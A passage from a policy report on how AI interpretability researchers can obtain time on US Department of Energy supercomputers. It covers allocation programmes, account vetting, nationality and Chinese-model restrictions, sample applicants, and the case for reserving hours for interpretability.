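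| Purchase | Anyone who can pay | At least 175,000 node-hours per six months | Start in any month | Lux |

Genesis is the only free route to Lux. According to the Department of Energy, the call for applications invited interdisciplinary teams to work on DOE's national challenges with new AI models. The winners get money and access to the Platform and to supercomputers across the national laboratories. The call opened in March 2026, and StorageReview expected the winners to start using Lux in October. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports more than 5,000 proposals, so at most about 6% succeeded.

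INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the largest of the older programmes. It allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, and announced 75 projects for 2026 (INCITE, 2025). Applicants can be from any country and have any source of funding. Outside experts rank the proposals, giving the most weight to potential impact, and the two centres check whether each team can use the machine effectively.

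An interpretability project can easily be too small for INCITE, which looks for work that less powerful computers can't do and steers most requests below a fifth of its average award to other programmes. If 75 projects share 60% of both machines, the average award is around 1.4 million node-hours, and a fifth of that is nearly 300,000. The largest autoencoder project for K3 described earlier would take about 3,000 node-hours on Lux. It might take 43,000 on Frontier, whose nodes are 13 to 26 times slower for this work, depending on the number format.

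INCITE is also slow. Applications for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026. If the calendar stays the same, someone with an idea today can apply next June and start in January 2028.

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) allocates 10% to 30% of the time on Frontier, Aurora, Polaris and Perlmutter, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). ASCR is the part of the DOE Office of Science that funds computing research. The Office of Science requires applicants to have funding already and to work in an area that supports the department's mission. The Department of Energy's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)* lists computer science among the areas the programme has supported, so interpretability researchers could apply.

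ALCF counted 56 ALCC projects in the round that began in July 2025. For the following round, Granted AI, a site that lists grants, gives about 40 million node-hours across the four machines. That would average roughly 700,000 per project if the number of projects stayed the same. The site's figures are second-hand, but its 20 million node-hours for Frontier is about a quarter of what the machine can provide in a year, which fits DOE's range.

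For most interpretability groups, the best route is probably the time that each centre's director can give out. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* says that about 10% of Frontier's hours are awarded this way. A typical grant of 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours would easily cover training ten autoencoders for each of K3's 93 layers, which would take about 390 node-hours on Lux and might take 7,000 on Frontier. It would not cover the larger project, which needs 43,000 node-hours. The gap between Lux and Frontier is wider for the smaller project because running K3 is a larger share of the work, and Lux can do that part in the faster FP8 format.

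These grants are mainly for preparing software and testing it at larger scale before an application to INCITE or ALCC, so a group with no plans to scale up might struggle to justify one. But the DOE Office of Science also lets centres use discretionary time for their own strategic goals, so a director who thought interpretability mattered could support it directly.

NERSC divides its computing time in a similar way. According to its *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*, Office of Science programme managers award time for research within DOE's mission, mostly once a year, and NERSC itself handles exploratory and teaching requests. An exploratory grant on Perlmutter would suit a study of a small model. The same process will probably apply to Doudna once it replaces Perlmutter as NERSC's main machine.

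Collaboration with a laboratory is less predictable. Oak Ridge invited teams to prepare their programs for Discovery, including AI applications and programs that did not yet run well on many GPUs. That call closed on 16 March 2026, according to insideHPC's *OLCF Issues Call for Mod/Sim Proposals for Next-Gen 'Discovery' Supercomputer* (2026). Argonne's inference service is open to anyone with an account at the laboratory or its computing centre, as Salim explains, and may already include Minerva. However, the service does not let users read or change a model's activations.

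No public application route leads to Equinox, Solstice or Cech yet.

### From approval to login

A successful application doesn't come with a password. For a discretionary project at Oak Ridge, the remaining steps are roughly these:

1. Export-control staff check whether the project will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data.
2. The lead researcher submits personal details to the laboratory's access system, which may take 15 days or more to process them.
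3. The researcher's institution signs a user agreement with UT-Battelle, which runs the laboratory, unless it already has one.
4. OLCF creates the project, and every member applies for an account, including the lead researcher.
5. Foreign members go through a further check, which takes 15 to 35 days.

Members can't apply for accounts until the project exists, so a team with a foreign member should allow at least 30 to 50 days for the personal checks, on top of the scientific review and any delay while the university's lawyers read the agreement. Large research universities probably have an agreement already, but a small nonprofit probably doesn't.

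### Security and nationality

The Genesis order told DOE to set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting" of anyone who uses the mission's resources, and called for "uniform and stringent" management of outsiders' access to data, models and computers. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) notes that the order did not specify who could use the Platform or how DOE would vet them, and predicts that the Platform would at first serve mainly federal researchers and a few partners. DOE has been more open than that, since universities lead most of the projects it selected in July, but it does not appear to have published one set of vetting rules for the whole Platform.

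OLCF runs Lux under the same "DOE Moderate" controls as Frontier, which allow export-controlled programs and data. Users of OLCF's other Moderate systems must prove their identity and then log in with a security token, and Lux users will probably have to do the same.

These controls should cause little trouble for someone studying a public model with public text. They could make a shared service like NDIF harder to run, because each person who sends an experiment might need a vetted account. A company considering letting outsiders study a closed model on a DOE machine would worry about leaks, since INCITE warns that the centres can't guarantee zero risk to stored information, and leaked parameters can't be taken back.

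Foreign nationals can use the machines. INCITE accepts applications from outside the United States, and OLCF's account instructions describe extra checks but list no excluded nationalities. In January 2026, though, eleven senators urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from working at the national laboratories, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). DOE does not seem to have announced such a ban for users of its open-research computers. A Chinese citizen should still ask the centre before planning a thesis that depends on one, because the laboratory decides whom to approve and the rules could change before the thesis is finished.

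### Chinese models

The Department of Energy (DOE) has published no ban that would clearly stop a research project from studying Chinese models. Its general policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names no countries or developers. When the department itself uses an open-source model, a security official must approve a risk assessment. However, the policy exempts basic and applied research and normally doesn't cover DOE grant recipients.

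Argonne appears more cautious about Chinese models. ALCF's *Using an Inference Endpoint*, a guide that was online in October 2025, gave DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model as examples of what users could run. By August 2026 the laboratory's catalogue had no Chinese models. A decision to avoid Chinese developers seems a likelier explanation than routine replacement of old models, because the catalogue still included Mixtral-8x22B, which came out before both DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model. Argonne has not publicly explained the change.

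Pressure against Chinese models is growing elsewhere in the government. In March 2026, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* noted that DeepSeek was not on the list of supply-chain risks, while Anthropic was in a public dispute over that designation. SamSearch's *US Targets Chinese AI Models Over Security Concerns*, a secondary account, reports that by August officials were moving towards measures short of a ban, including limits on federal purchases of Chinese models, warnings to developers, and possible trade restrictions on the companies. Downloading free model parameters for an experiment isn't a purchase, but a cautious security officer might treat it as one.

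A researcher who wants to load K3 on Frontier or Lux should therefore get written permission from the centre first. If the centre refuses, ALCF and Salim list several other large models from the United States and Europe, including Llama-3.1-405B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Mistral Large 3. These are good enough for developing most methods, but they would be less useful to a group that wants to know what K3 itself does, or whether some behaviour appears only at 2.8 trillion parameters.

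### Four applicants

The outcomes below are inferences from the published rules. Reviewers have a lot of discretion, and none of these applicants is a real case.

A university group with a DOE grant is in the best position. If the grant is a Genesis award, the group may get time on Lux, provided the interpretability work is part of the funded project. A team explaining how its own fusion model makes predictions should meet that condition easily. A group with another DOE grant can apply for ALCC, NERSC or discretionary time. An application to study deception in language models under a fusion grant would be more likely to fail, because the connection to the grant would be hard to defend. The group could apply under computer science instead, but it would have to persuade reviewers that DOE needs to understand the AI systems it uses.

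A nonprofit AI safety organisation has a harder time getting access. Nonprofits made up only 13 of the 342 institutions in the Genesis projects selected in July, according to the Department of Energy. ALCC's eligibility rules mention universities, laboratories, agencies and industry, and INCITE's list is much the same. These lists may not be meant to exclude nonprofits, but a donor-funded organisation would also have to show how its work fits DOE's mission. Its best chance is probably to join a university's application as a partner. It could apply on its own for discretionary time on Frontier, where the most likely obstacle is the requirement that applicants be preparing for something bigger. NAIRR may be a better choice, since interpretability is one of its stated goals.

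A foreign doctoral student will probably get an account, but only as part of someone else's project. INCITE's early-career track requires a doctorate from the last ten years, so a student can't lead an application there. Once a supervisor has an approved project, the main obstacles are paperwork and a check that takes 15 to 35 days. The Genesis order's fellowships would include access to the Platform, but not for studying AI itself. A student from China faces a higher risk of refusal or long delay, though there are no public figures on how often either happens.

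A small company can apply to INCITE, ALCC or the discretionary programme, or join a Genesis team, as many companies have. The computing is free if the company publishes its results, though OLCF requires industrial discretionary projects to send quarterly reports. If the company wants to keep its results secret, it must pay the full cost, and the minimum purchase on Lux would be too large for most start-ups. An interpretability company that sells monitoring tools might publish its method and keep the product built on it proprietary, but it should agree this with the centre before running anything.

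### How scarce the hours are

Divided evenly among the 297 projects, Lux's 1.75 million Genesis node-hours a year would give each about 5,900 node-hours, or 47,000 GPU-hours. That is about the same as running one node for two-thirds of the year. The largest K3 autoencoder project would need just over half of that time.

DOE won't divide the hours evenly. Many teams may barely use Lux because their simulations run better on Frontier, while one team training a large model could use the shares of dozens of others. The average share will also shrink if DOE adds projects faster than it adds machines. Even so, a Genesis team that wants a few hundred node-hours to study the inside of its own model should get them without much difficulty, though places in the programme are scarce.

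Frontier has more room for discretionary projects. If they get a tenth of its node-hours, that is about 8 million a year, or more than 400 grants of 20,000 each. OLCF gives these projects lower priority than INCITE and ALCC ones, so their jobs may wait longer in the queue. Longer waits would frustrate a researcher making small changes all afternoon, but they matter less for training autoencoders overnight.

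### Interpretability work that has received DOE time

DOE's award announcements contain no clear example of a project devoted to interpretability or AI safety. A few may exist, because the complete lists contain hundreds of projects, and one with a title about materials or biology could include some interpretability work.

The nearest precedent is AuroraGPT, a language model for science developed at Argonne National Laboratory. Argonne says the AuroraGPT team, led by Rick Stevens, received 770,000 node-hours on Aurora and 150,000 on Polaris through INCITE in 2025. The same round included 780,000 node-hours on Frontier for "trustworthy and scalable" AI modelling of molten salts, but that was a chemistry project. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that six of its teams had won time from INCITE or NAIRR to train and test AI models for science.

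These awards show that DOE's reviewers accept building a language model as a proper use of a supercomputer. Research into how one works shouldn't be much harder to justify. AuroraGPT could be a good subject, because Argonne has several versions that differ in their final stage of training, some of which used examples of preferred and rejected answers. A researcher with the parameters could compare the versions layer by layer to see what the final stage changed. Argonne's staff are the obvious people to start, since they have the model, the machine and accounts on it.

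### Should DOE reserve a share?

DOE could set aside some hours for interpretability, and the amount needed is small. One per cent of the Genesis half of Lux is 17,500 node-hours a year, about as much as three average Genesis projects would get. That would be enough for 45 studies that each train ten autoencoders for every layer of K3, at about 390 node-hours per study. Those node-hours equal 140,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at Sarı's median price for a B200.

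Supporters could point out that the current routes suit large projects in established sciences. A good interpretability proposal can fail because it is too small for INCITE, doesn't fit a Genesis challenge and has no DOE grant behind it. INCITE already reserves 10% of its time for early-career researchers, so DOE accepts that open competition can miss people it wants to support. The department also has a practical interest in interpretability research, since it has asked for "interpretable" AI in some of its own challenges and, FedScoop reports, is looking for open-weight models to adapt for science. It would help to know how those models reach their answers before relying on them in a nuclear plant.

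The objections to reserving time for interpretability are stronger than the small amount of time involved suggests. Genesis turned away thousands of proposals, and every reserved hour would be taken from another scientist who could use it. Zhang describes how Gil already has to defend the programme against reports that it diverts money from other research, and reserving time for a subject outside the order's stated purpose would invite another complaint. There might also be too few good applicants. The field has only a few hundred researchers, many of them at companies with their own GPUs, and the rest made little visible use of Polaris and Perlmutter. Reserved hours could then go unused or go to weak projects, and some teams would relabel ordinary performance tests as interpretability to get them.

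Most of these problems have simple remedies. DOE could start with a small share, have interpretability researchers review the proposals, and return unclaimed hours to the general pool every three months. The objection about the order's purpose is harder to answer for Lux, but it doesn't apply to Frontier, whose hours the order doesn't reserve. OLCF could run a trial on Frontier using discretionary time, without a new law. About 100,000 node-hours a year, a little over 1% of the discretionary pool, would support 14 K3 studies of 7,000 node-hours each. If hardly anyone applied, DOE would have used little machine time to learn that a larger share wasn't worth arguing for.
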